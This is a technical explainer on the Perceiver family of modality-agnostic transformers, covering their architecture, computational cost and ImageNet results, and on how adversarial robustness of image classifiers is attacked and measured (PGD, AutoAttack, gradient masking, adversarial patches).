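# Modality-agnostic transformers such as the Perceiver, and their robustness to adversarial inputs

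## What are modality-agnostic transformers and adversarial inputs?

A modality-agnostic transformer is a neural network that handles several kinds of data, or modalities, with one main architecture. Modalities include images, audio, text and the point clouds that laser scanners produce, and most networks for perception suit only one. The best-known example is the Perceiver, which Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Perceiver* (2021).

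An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers don't yet know whether a general architecture is easier or harder to fool this way than a network built for images. Nobody appears to have published an attack study of a Perceiver, so most of the evidence is indirect, drawn from how attention works and from attacks on other models, mainly image transformers and convolutional networks.

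### Convolution and its assumptions

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image with small filters, which are grids of weights that often cover 3 × 3 pixels. The network places a filter over one part of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and stores the sum of the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation, using the same weights across the whole image. For a colour image with three channels, a 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights.

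This procedure builds in assumptions about the data, called inductive biases. One is that nearby pixels are related. Each filter covers a small window, so the network relates neighbouring pixels more easily than distant ones. Another is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The filter's weights don't change as it moves, so an ear in the corner of a photograph produces the same response as an ear in the centre. Jaegle and colleagues add that stacking small filters in layers suits patterns that recur at different scales.

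These biases let a CNN process large images with relatively few parameters, but they also tie it to grids of pixels. An engineer working with a stereo pair of images must decide at what stage to merge the two views. A two-dimensional grid is not an obvious choice for sound, and a laser scanner's points do not lie on a fixed grid.

### Attention and its cost

Transformers replace the sliding filter with attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of a translation model. The input is a list of n elements, each a vector of numbers. From every element the network computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value, using weights that it learns in training. It takes the dot product of one element's query with every element's key, so that a close match gives a high score. It divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the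 query and key vectors, and passes them through the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The output for that element is the weighted average of all the values. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ. Without the division by √dₖ, long vectors would therefore give large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes.

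In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same array, whereas in cross-attention the queries come from one array and the keys and values from another.

The formula does not use an element's position in the list. If the elements are reordered, each query is still compared with the same keys, and the weighted average of the values does not change. Without information about position, a transformer would process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same set of words. Designers therefore give each element a position encoding, which is a set of features that mark its place. They either compute these features from sine and cosine waves or let the network learn them.

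The drawback of self-attention is that it compares every query with every key, so n elements need n² scores, and doubling the input quadruples the work. The work of a convolution grows only in proportion to n. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so self-attention between single pixels would take about 2.5 billion scores for each of the several attention operations that every layer runs in parallel. One second of raw audio has around 50,000 samples, so it would need a similar number of scores.

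Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* with the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as one element. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of P × P pixels. With P = 16, the 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches, and the number of scores falls from 2.5 billion to 38,416. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The ViT strings them into one vector, multiplies that by a learned matrix and adds a learned position encoding. It also puts an extra learned element at the start of the list and uses that element's final state to classify the image.

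The ViT keeps little of the CNN's inductive bias. Its design uses the image's two-dimensional layout only to cut the image into patches and to stretch the position encodings to fit a new resolution. At the start of training, the encodings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the ViT has to learn this from a lot of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Without strong regularisation, the ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable ResNets, a standard family of CNNs. After pre-training on about 300 million images, the ViTs beat the ResNet-based models on every benchmark in the comparison.

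A ViT is still not modality-agnostic. As Jaegle and colleagues point out, its patch step is a two-dimensional convolution, which restricts it to data on a grid. The Perceiver drops that step and reads all 50,176 pixels by cross-attention into a small latent array, a fixed set of learned vectors.

### Adversarial inputs

Take a classifier with weights θ, an image x and its correct label y. The loss L(θ, x, y) is the number that training drives down; it rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a set of permitted changes. For the most common such set, the problem is

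maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the image, and ε is the perturbation budget. All images within the budget form a "ball" around x. The altered image must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1. If it meets these conditions and the classifier's top label is no longer y, it is an adversarial input. The attacker wants a wrong label but uses the loss as a stand-in, because the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient to follow.

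Many tests on ImageNet use ε = 4/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by at most 4, about 1.6% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The difference is very hard to see on a screen, but the attacker can change all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image at once and choose whether to raise or lower each one.

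The standard way to search for such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). Its update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

and it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original image or, more often, from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, with the weights held fixed.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move each value by the step size α in that direction, so that the loss rises.
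4. Project the result back into the permitted set (the Π in the formula): reset any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range to its nearest end.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Suppose a red value starts at 120, the budget ε is 4 and α is 1. If the gradient stays positive, the value climbs to 124 in four rounds, and the projection then keeps it there. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

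Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to classify the altered images correctly. Formally, it minimises over θ the average of the maximum above. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3% but made the network much more robust. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of the images correctly. The share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack is called its robust accuracy.

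These attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker knew the weights and could compute the gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on one model and uses it against another. The same defended network kept 50.0% accuracy under a 7-step white-box PGD attack. It kept 64.2% when the altered images for the same attack came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. Surviving a transfer attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a white-box one.

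### When a robustness figure can mislead

A failed attack does not prove that no better attack exists, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. PGD in particular depends on its settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, and built AutoAttack to avoid both. AutoAttack runs four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

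- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, on the cross-entropy loss
- the same algorithm on a loss that stays the same if one multiplies all the model's output scores by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and searches at random, guided only by the model's output scores

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. On 49 published defences without random components, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack has since become a common benchmark. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench,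 a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models.

The largest corrections often involve gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attack. One defence in the AutoAttack tests kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the version with the other loss. Overconfidence alone can cause masking. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided one such model's output scores by a constant, which does not change its decisions, PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

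Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as an attack without access to the weights doing better than a white-box one, or a larger budget not making an attack more successful. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model can pass these checks and still mask its gradients. Masking is just as much a danger when comparing two architectures that nobody designed as defences, because the one with less useful gradients will look more robust.

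### Patches and common corruptions

Some attackers do not need to conceal their changes to an image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced one small region of the image with an unrestricted pattern and left the rest unchanged. (An adversarial patch is unrelated to the patches into which a ViT divides an image, although the two may overlap.) They optimised the patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a CNN labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, the CNN labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argue that a classifier which must name one object per image learns to pick the most conspicuous one, and that the sticker is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.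 A model that is robust to faint changes across a whole image may not be robust to such patches.

Common corruptions are forms of damage, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, that are not designed to fool a particular classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-C test, which uses 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. ImageNet-C measures a classifier's average accuracy across these corruptions, while an adversarial test measures its worst-case accuracy under small changes designed to fool it.

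A rough calculation shows that the difference is large. Suppose that the loss is nearly linear close to the image and that each of the 150,528 colour values has the same influence on it. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction adds up 150,528 small effects. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so their total is typically only √150,528, or about 388, times one such effect. The attack is therefore about 388 times as strong as noise of equal size. Real networks are not linear, but the point holds for them too. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Good results on ImageNet-C therefore cannot replace testing a model against attacks.

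### Two opposing expectations

A Perceiver could be harder to fool than a CNN if some of the CNN's weaknesses come from assumptions about images that the Perceiver does not make. For example, small filters may encourage a network to rely on local texture, which an attacker can alter easily. Architecture can affect robustness. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, changed three components of a ResNet and raised its robust accuracy after adversarial training from 28.1% to 35.0% at ε = 4/255. The improved network was still convolutional, so this result is not evidence that removing convolution helps.

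The contrary expectation arises because ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, even if a small perturbation can destroy its correlation with that label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. To show that useful but non-robust features carry real information, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A dog with an invisible perturbation might now be labelled "cat", so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still reached good accuracy on unaltered test images.

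A Perceiver can combine any pixel with any other, so it may be able to use more of these fragile patterns than a CNN can, and nothing in its architecture discourages their use. This is an inference from the work of Ilyas and colleagues, not one of their findings. Their account is also incomplete, as they acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", inputs that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the fragile features are useful in the way ordinary image features are.

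If the fragile patterns lie in the data, changing the architecture will not do much, because any accurate model will tend to find them. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence for this. They built training sets that kept only the features one network relied on, and each set produced the same robustness, or lack of it, in networks of other architectures. But this work predates the ViT, so the result may not extend to models without convolution. Comparing a ViT with a CNN is also difficult because the ViT needs more data to reach the same accuracy. If the two were trained differently, a gap in robustness may reflect the training rather than the architecture.

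## How does a Perceiver read any input and produce any output?

A Perceiver treats every input as a list of vectors. It uses cross-attention to read this list into an array of vectors called latents, and most of the remaining computation takes place among these latents. The original Perceiver of 2021 turned the latents into a class label. Its successor, Perceiver IO, adds a second cross-attention that can produce other outputs, such as text or a value for every pixel of a video frame.

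### From a photograph to an input array

Suppose the input is a photograph from ImageNet, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. Each of the 50,176 pixels becomes one element of the input array, which Jaegle and colleagues call the byte array. Each element is a vector that begins with the pixel's red, green and blue values.

The element also needs a position encoding. The Perceiver uses Fourier features for this, which are the values of sine and cosine waves of many frequencies at the pixel's location. It first rescales the horizontal and vertical coordinates so that each runs from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other. For a coordinate x and a frequency fₖ, the two features are

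sin(fₖπx) and cos(fₖπx)

A wave with frequency 1 completes one cycle across the image. The K frequencies rise in equal steps from 1 to μ/2, where μ is the number of pixels along the side. Here μ is 224, so the fastest wave has frequency 112 and completes a cycle every two pixels, which is the fastest the pixel grid can represent.

The network needs both slow and fast waves. The coordinates of neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.009. Over that distance the slowest wave changes by less than 0.03, while the fastest changes sign, which makes the two pixels easy to tell apart. But the fastest wave repeats every two pixels, so only the slower ones can distinguish one side of the image from the other.

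The encoding also includes x itself, so each coordinate contributes K sines, K cosines and one raw value. An input with d dimensions needs d(2K + 1) numbers per element. With 64 frequencies, an image needs 2 × (2 × 64 + 1) = 258 position numbers per pixel. Adding the three colour values brings the total to 261 per pixel, or about 13.1 million for the whole input array, of which 150,528 are colour values.

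Jaegle and colleagues chose some of these details by trial. An earlier scheme from computer graphics doubles the frequency at every step, but in some experiments it became numerically unstable beyond about 15 frequencies. Language models usually add the position encoding to each element's content, but the Perceiver worked better with the two side by side in one longer vector. The network overfitted when the team measured positions relative to the full photograph instead of the random crop used in training. They suspect it could recognise a training image from a few pixels if the same colour always occurred at the same position.

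### Reading the pixels into the latents

For ImageNet, the latent array has 512 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The network learns their starting values during training, so these values are the same for every image.

1. Learned linear layers compute a key and a value from each pixel's vector, and a query from each latent. All of these have 261 numbers.
2. The model takes the dot product of every query with every key, which gives 512 × 50,176 = 25,690,112 scores. The softmax turns each latent's 50,176 scores into weights.
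3. Each latent receives the weighted average of the pixels' values. A linear layer expands this average from 261 numbers to 1,024, and the model adds the result to the latent's previous vector.
4. A small network of two linear layers, with a nonlinear function between them, processes each latent separately.

The result is again 512 vectors of 1,024 numbers, however many pixels went in. Everything the model uses from the image has to pass through this array, a restriction known as the latent bottleneck. The array has far fewer vectors than the image has pixels, but it holds 524,288 numbers, more than three times as many as the image has colour values. The restriction comes from the fact that each reading yields only 512 averages, and an average can blend many pixels into one. In the trained ImageNet model the weights are very sparse, so each latent draws mainly on a small share of the pixels.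 Jaegle and colleagues compare the process to clustering, with the latents as cluster centres.

### Why depth no longer depends on input size

Six layers of self-attention follow the cross-attention, and in these the latents attend to one another. The full ImageNet model repeats this pattern eight times and so has 48 latent layers. The table shows how many scores a single attention operation, or head, computes.

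| Operation | Calculation | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention between all pixels, one layer | 50,176² | about 2.5 billion |
| Cross-attention from latents to pixels, once | 512 × 50,176 | about 25.7 million |
| Self-attention between latents, one layer | 512² | 262,144 |
| Self-attention between latents, 48 layers | 48 × 512² | about 12.6 million |

Write M for the number of input elements, N for the number of latents and L for the number of latent layers. One cross-attention compares N queries with M keys, so its cost grows with MN. Each latent layer compares N queries with N keys, so L layers cost LN². The total is

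O(MN + LN²)

where O(…) means "grows in proportion to". An ordinary transformer with L layers costs O(LM²), so depth multiplies a term that contains the input size. In the Perceiver, L multiplies only N², and the designer chooses N. Adding a layer costs the same for a small image as for a large one.

If the image grows to 448 × 448 pixels, the cross-attention needs four times as many scores, about 103 million, while the latent layers need the same number as before. Self-attention between the pixels would need sixteen times as many as before, about 40 billion in every layer.

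Counting only attention scores underestimates the computation in the latent layers, because each layer also multiplies its vectors by large weight matrices. Jaegle and colleagues give a total of 404.3 billion arithmetic operations for a model with one cross-attention and 48 latent layers, and 707.2 billion for the same model with eight cross-attentions. These totals imply about 43 billion operations per cross-attention and 7.5 billion per latent layer. One cross-attention therefore takes about as much computation as six latent layers, whereas counting scores alone would put the figure at 98. A latent layer still takes little enough computation that many can be stacked, and the model needs them. A network of eight cross-attentions with no latent layers reached only 45.3% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.0% for the full design.

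### Reading the same image eight times

After six latent layers, the Perceiver attends to the image again, using queries computed from the updated latents. What the latents already hold therefore affects which pixels they draw on next. Jaegle and colleagues plotted the scores of each cross-attention over a photograph of a dog. The dog is clearly visible in the first plot, while the later plots show regular plaid patterns that differ from one cross-attention to the next. These patterns do not appear in models with learned positions, so they probably come at least partly from the Fourier features.

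The first cross-attention has its own weights. The other seven share one set, because training became unstable when all eight shared weights. The six latent layers also use the same weights in every round. Sharing cuts the model from 326.2 million parameters to 44.9 million and greatly reduces overfitting, but it does not reduce computation.

This makes the Perceiver similar to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence by applying the same weights at every step and carrying a state forward. In the Perceiver, the latent array is the state, and each step is a cross-attention and six latent layers. A recurrent network normally receives a new item at each step, such as the next word of a sentence, whereas the Perceiver receives the same complete image every time.

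Reading the input repeatedly through cross-attention helps only a little. Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.7% with one cross-attention and 78.0% with eight spread through the network. When Jaegle and colleagues placed all eight at the start, accuracy fell to 73.7%, so the benefit seems to depend on processing the latents between readings. Perceiver IO reads the input only once on ImageNet, because the other seven readings add 303 billion operations for a small gain. A result about repeated cross-attention would therefore not apply to every Perceiver.

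After the last round, the original Perceiver averages the 512 latents into one vector of 1,024 numbers. A final linear layer turns this vector into 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class.

### Learned positions and mixed inputs

Fourier features give the network the two-dimensional layout of the image. To test the network without them, Jaegle and colleagues replaced them with a learned vector of 128 numbers for each pixel. These vectors start out random and change during training along with the other weights, so the network has to learn from the data which pixels are neighbours. The learned vectors made training unstable with eight cross-attentions, so this model had only one. Losing the layout lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, from 76.7% for the single-reading model with Fourier features to 70.9%.

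Fourier features extend easily to other kinds of data. Sound has one coordinate, time, so d = 1. Video has two coordinates in space and one in time, so d = 3. A point cloud also has three coordinates, but its points do not lie on a grid, so there is no natural upper limit for the frequencies. Jaegle and colleagues set the maximum to 1,120, ten times the value for images.

All elements of an input array must have the same length, even when the input mixes modalities. In a test on video clips with sound, the Perceiver received 12,544 small blocks of video and 480 segments of audio in a single list. A video block has more numbers than an audio segment, so the team appended a learned vector to every element, using the same vector for all elements of a modality. The video vector had four numbers, and the audio vector had as many as it took to make the lengths equal. These vectors also let the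 network distinguish sound from picture. Since both are in the same list, a latent can draw on both in one reading, and the designer does not have to decide at what stage to merge them.

Jaegle and colleagues argue that position features do not bring back the assumptions about images that the Perceiver was meant to avoid, because the model can learn to use the features or ignore them, whereas a CNN's filters force it to treat neighbouring pixels together. Adapting the features to a new kind of data also takes much less work than designing a new architecture. Carreira, Koppula and colleagues (2022) object in *HiP* that someone still has to choose the number of dimensions, the number of frequencies and the maximum frequency for each modality, and that the features take up a lot of memory. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 has 1.6 million pixels. They estimate that 258 features per pixel would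 occupy 13 gigabytes, which corresponds to a batch of eight clips at four bytes per number.

### Output queries

Averaging the latents gives one vector, which suits a task with one answer. *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud et al., 2021) replaces the averaging with a decoder that uses cross-attention in the opposite direction. The keys and values come from the latents, and the queries come from a new array with one vector for each desired output, which identifies that output. A small network then converts the attention result for each query into the corresponding output.

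For a task with P outputs, the decoder computes PN scores, and the total complexity becomes O(MN + LN² + PN), which is still linear in the size of the input and of the output. Each output depends only on its own query and the latents, so the decoder can compute outputs in any order or leave some out. Jaegle and colleagues relied on this when they trained a model to reconstruct video, sound and a class label together. The full output had more than 800,000 elements, too many to compute at once, so in training they computed only 512 pixels, 512 audio samples and the label for each example. At test time they produced the full output in batches.

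The simplest query, used for a class label, is a single learned vector of 1,024 numbers that is the same for every image. The decoder uses it to read from the 512 latents and turns the result into 1,000 class scores. The original Perceiver gives every latent a weight of 1/512, but this decoder's weights depend on the image, so it can give more weight to the latents that matter most for that image.

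Predicting hidden text takes more queries, one for each hidden byte. Perceiver IO can read text as raw bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store characters, without first splitting it into words or word fragments. The input is a list of 2,048 bytes. For each one, the model looks up a learned vector for the byte's value and adds another for its position. In training, a special symbol replaces the bytes of 15% of the words, and the model has to predict the original bytes. If "bear" is hidden in "the bear sleeps", the missing letters are bytes 5 to 8, so the decoder uses the learned queries for those four positions. Each query specifies only a position, so the information about the missing letter has to come from the latents, which the model computes from the input, including the rest of the sentence. The output for each position is a set of scores over the possible bytes.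 This model has 256 latents, so reading the text takes 2,048 × 256 = 524,288 attention scores, an eighth of what one layer of self-attention between the bytes would need.

Optical flow is the apparent movement of each pixel between two video frames. The model outputs two numbers per pixel, the horizontal and vertical shift. Jaegle and colleagues used frames of 368 × 496, or 182,528 pixels. For each pixel, they took the 3 × 3 square around it in both frames, which gives 54 colour values (9 pixels × 3 colour channels × 2 frames), and added 258 position features. They built each pixel's query from the same features as its input element, so the query includes what the frames look like at that point as well as its position, and they found that this helped. Changing the frames therefore changes the queries as well as the latents, whereas the queries for a class label or a hidden byte are the same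 for every input.

Attention layers normally add their result to the query that produced it. In another, smaller change, the flow decoder omits this step because the network would otherwise have to express movement as a correction to a mixture of colours and sine waves.

Queries for other tasks combine the same components. To reconstruct video and sound together, Perceiver IO uses queries that each contain position features and a learned vector for the modality. To perform eight language tasks with one model, it uses one learned query per task.

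### The Set Transformer

Before the Perceiver, *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used a few learned vectors to read from a long list. It was designed for sets, in which the order of the elements has no meaning. The learned vectors are called inducing points. The term comes from sparse Gaussian processes, a statistical method that represents a large dataset by a few well-chosen points, as the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) also notes.

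In each layer of the Set Transformer, m inducing points first read from the n elements of the set by cross-attention, and then the elements read from the updated inducing points. Information passes between elements only through the inducing points. Lee and colleagues give the example of finding clusters among points on a plane. The inducing points could spread out over the plane like a grid, and the network could compare two data points by their distances to the grid. Each layer takes O(nm) computation instead of O(n²). At the end, a few more learned vectors, called seed vectors, read from the set and produce the output.

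The Perceiver's encoder is the first step of such a layer, and Perceiver IO's queries for class labels work much like seed vectors. The Perceiver's new idea was to run most of its layers on the latents alone. The Set Transformer returns to the full set in every layer, so L layers require O(LMN) computation, and each added layer requires a lot of computation when the input is large. With 50,176 pixels and 512 inducing points, 48 Set Transformer layers would compute about 2.5 billion scores. A Perceiver with one cross-attention and 48 latent layers computes about 38 million.

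### Perceiver AR and the Hierarchical Perceiver

Some later models use only the Perceiver's reading step, as several image-and-language models do with the Perceiver Resampler. Two papers from 2022 instead changed the architecture.

Perceiver AR is a version of the Perceiver that generates text, images or music one element at a time, so it must predict each element from the earlier ones alone. The original design does not allow this, because every latent reads the whole input, including the element to be predicted. *General-purpose, long-context autoregressive modeling with Perceiver AR* (Hawthorne, Jaegle and colleagues, 2022) solves the problem by tying each of the N latents to one of the last N elements of the input. In most of the paper's experiments, each latent's query comes from its own element instead of from a learned vector, and the latent's final state predicts the next element.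 A mask prevents each latent from reading anything after its own element. With eight elements and three latents, for instance, the latent for the sixth element cannot read the seventh or the eighth. The latent layers need the same mask, since a latent could otherwise get information about the element it must predict from a later latent.

The computation still scales as O(MN + LN²), so the input can be very long. In one test, a model with 1,024 latents and six latent layers processed lists of 131,072 elements, in which the first half was random bytes and the second half mirrored the first. It predicted the second half of 12 new lists without error. One cross-attention can therefore pick out a single element among more than 100,000. This does not show how much detail survives in an image classifier's latents, because they have to summarise the whole image, whereas each latent in Perceiver AR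 only has to hold the information for one prediction.

All latents in Perceiver AR share the same weights, so the number of latents can change after training. Hawthorne and colleagues trained a model with 1,024 latents, and it still worked with 16. With 16, it generated a 64 × 64 image in 2.0 minutes instead of 3.7, at somewhat lower quality.

The Hierarchical Perceiver, or HiP, handles larger inputs by reading them in parts. It relies on many neighbouring pixels staying close together when an image is turned into a list row by row. One version divides the 50,176 pixels into 16 groups of 3,136, each containing 14 complete rows. Each group has 128 latents that read only its own pixels. The model then merges the results into a list of 2,048 vectors, divides it into four groups and repeats the process, until a single group covers the whole image. Most of the layers are in this last stage, where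 attention is global again.

HiP gives up some generality in return, because it relies on elements close together in the list being related. When Carreira and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, each group held pixels from all over the picture, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.0% to 76.3%. The order of the list makes no difference to the original Perceiver, as long as each element keeps its position features. HiP's reliance on order is an inductive bias, but a weaker one than a CNN's, because it also suits sound, text and video.

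HiP also makes learned positions work for large inputs. Before training on class labels, the model learns to fill in images with 85% of their pixels hidden. The query for each hidden pixel is its learned position vector, which has only 32 numbers. The model can restore the right colour only if that vector identifies the pixel's location, so this task trains the position vectors much more directly than a single label per image does. HiP reached 81.0% accuracy with this pretraining and 70.1% without it. Learned positions may therefore have performed poorly in the original Perceiver because of the training task rather than the architecture.

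### What remains specific to a modality

The models in these papers share an architecture but not weights, so a Perceiver trained to classify photographs cannot process text. Jaegle and colleagues trained a new model for each kind of data and adjusted its size to the task. Perceiver IO has 256 latents for text, 512 for ImageNet and 2,048 for optical flow.

The input also needs some preparation. Images can go in as raw pixels and text as raw bytes, but a video clip is too large to go in pixel by pixel, so its pixels are grouped into blocks. In the test with sound, each of the 12,544 video blocks covered 8 × 8 pixels in two successive frames, and each audio segment held 128 samples. HiP could drop this grouping. Position features depend on the modality unless the network learns them, and someone has to design the output queries for each new task.

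Training also adds knowledge about the data. Researchers extend a small dataset by showing the network altered copies of each example, which is called data augmentation. They crop, flip and recolour images, assuming that these changes do not affect what the picture shows. The same changes do not suit every kind of data, since a flipped sentence would be useless for training. The original Perceiver paper lists augmentation and position encoding as the two modality-specific parts that remain. Carreira and colleagues have the model learn its position encodings, but they still depend on augmentation.

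One version of Perceiver IO for ImageNet first applies a convolutional layer and a pooling step, which reduce the image to a 56 × 56 grid (3,136 elements). This raised accuracy from 79.0% to 82.1%. It also restores part of a CNN's inductive bias where an altered image enters the network, so an attack on this version would not show how a Perceiver without convolution behaves.

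## How well does one design handle images, audio and text?

In its first tests, published in 2021, the Perceiver was about as accurate as two standard image classifiers, came close to the best sound classifiers and did clearly worse than a specialised network on point clouds. Perceiver IO, published the same year, matched a well-known text model while taking raw bytes as input. Plain transformers can now process individual pixels too, and several recent scientific models use the Perceiver as one component of a larger network.

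### Accuracy on photographs

Jaegle and colleagues trained the Perceiver on ImageNet for 120 passes through the data. Its highest-scoring class was correct for 78.0% of held-out images, a measure called top-1 accuracy. The published top-1 figures were 77.6% for ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers, and 77.9% for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized ViT with 16 × 16-pixel patches. These differences are too small to rank the three models.

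When trained with the Perceiver's Fourier position features as extra input, ResNet-50 reached 73.5% and the ViT 76.7%, both below their published figures. The Perceiver's result therefore doesn't seem to come simply from having position features that the other two models lacked.

The best network trained on ImageNet alone reached 86.5% at the time, well ahead of both the Perceiver and the ViT. The ViT figure also reflects an early training method. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but uses a training method designed for smaller datasets, and *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 81.8% for it. The Perceiver therefore matched the ViT as it was first trained, but fell short of what a ViT of that size could reach with better training.

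Perceiver IO scored 79.0%, against 78.6% for the original design with the same training, so the new decoder made little difference on this task. Pretraining on an internal collection of 300 million labelled images helped much more, raising Perceiver IO's score to 84.5%, or 86.4% with a convolutional layer at the input. The largest pretrained ViT in the comparison reached 88.6% with three times as many parameters.

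Reading raw pixels takes a lot of computation even with a small latent array. Jaegle and colleagues list 407 billion arithmetic operations per image for Perceiver IO, 55.4 billion for ViT-B/16 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. Some papers count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which accounts for at most a factor of two in these differences.

### What happens when the pixels are shuffled

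A second experiment tested how much each network relies on the image grid. Jaegle and colleagues first attached the Fourier features to every pixel, then shuffled the pixels of every image in the same random order. Each pixel kept the features describing its original location, but its new neighbours came from elsewhere in the image. A network could still work out the layout from the features, but its filters or patches no longer provided it automatically.

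| Model (all with position features) | Normal order | Shuffled | Pixels that one unit of the first layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5% | 39.4% | 49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7% | 61.7% | 256 |
| Transformer on 64 × 64 images | 57.0% | 57.0% | 4,096 |
| Perceiver, Fourier features | 78.0% | 78.0% | 50,176 |
| Perceiver, learned positions | 70.9% | 70.9% | 50,176 |

ResNet-50 lost 34 percentage points and the ViT lost 15. The team attributes the difference to the ResNet's heavier use of convolution. Almost every ResNet layer is a convolution, while the ViT convolves only once, to form its patches, and then uses attention.

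The Perceiver's accuracy did not change because its output does not depend on the order of its inputs, as long as each pixel keeps its position features. The result therefore follows from the architecture and does not show that the network learned to cope with damaged images.

The shuffling is also not an attack, because nobody chooses the pattern to cause a mistake, every image gets the same one, and the networks train on shuffled images. An adversary who changes a pixel's colour changes the key and value that the Perceiver computes from it, and insensitivity to order doesn't protect against that. The Perceiver would also receive a different image if someone scrambled a photograph before the model attached the position features, because each colour would get a new location.

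In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a ViT with 16 × 16 patches, swapping random pairs of pixels in the same way for every image. With 10,000 swaps, which affect about 40% of the pixels, accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 80.5%. With 25,000 swaps, which move almost every pixel, it fell to 57.6%. This 25-point drop is larger than the 15-point drop in the earlier test, perhaps because these pixels carried no individual position features. Removing the patches' position encodings lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. A ViT evidently gets most of its information about local structure from the patches.

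### Transformers that read single pixels

The transformer in the table is a weak baseline. It had no latent array, so the team had to shrink the images to 64 × 64 pixels, and it reached only 57.0% accuracy. Later work contradicts the conclusion one might draw from this result alone, that a transformer needs either patches or a latent array to classify photographs well.

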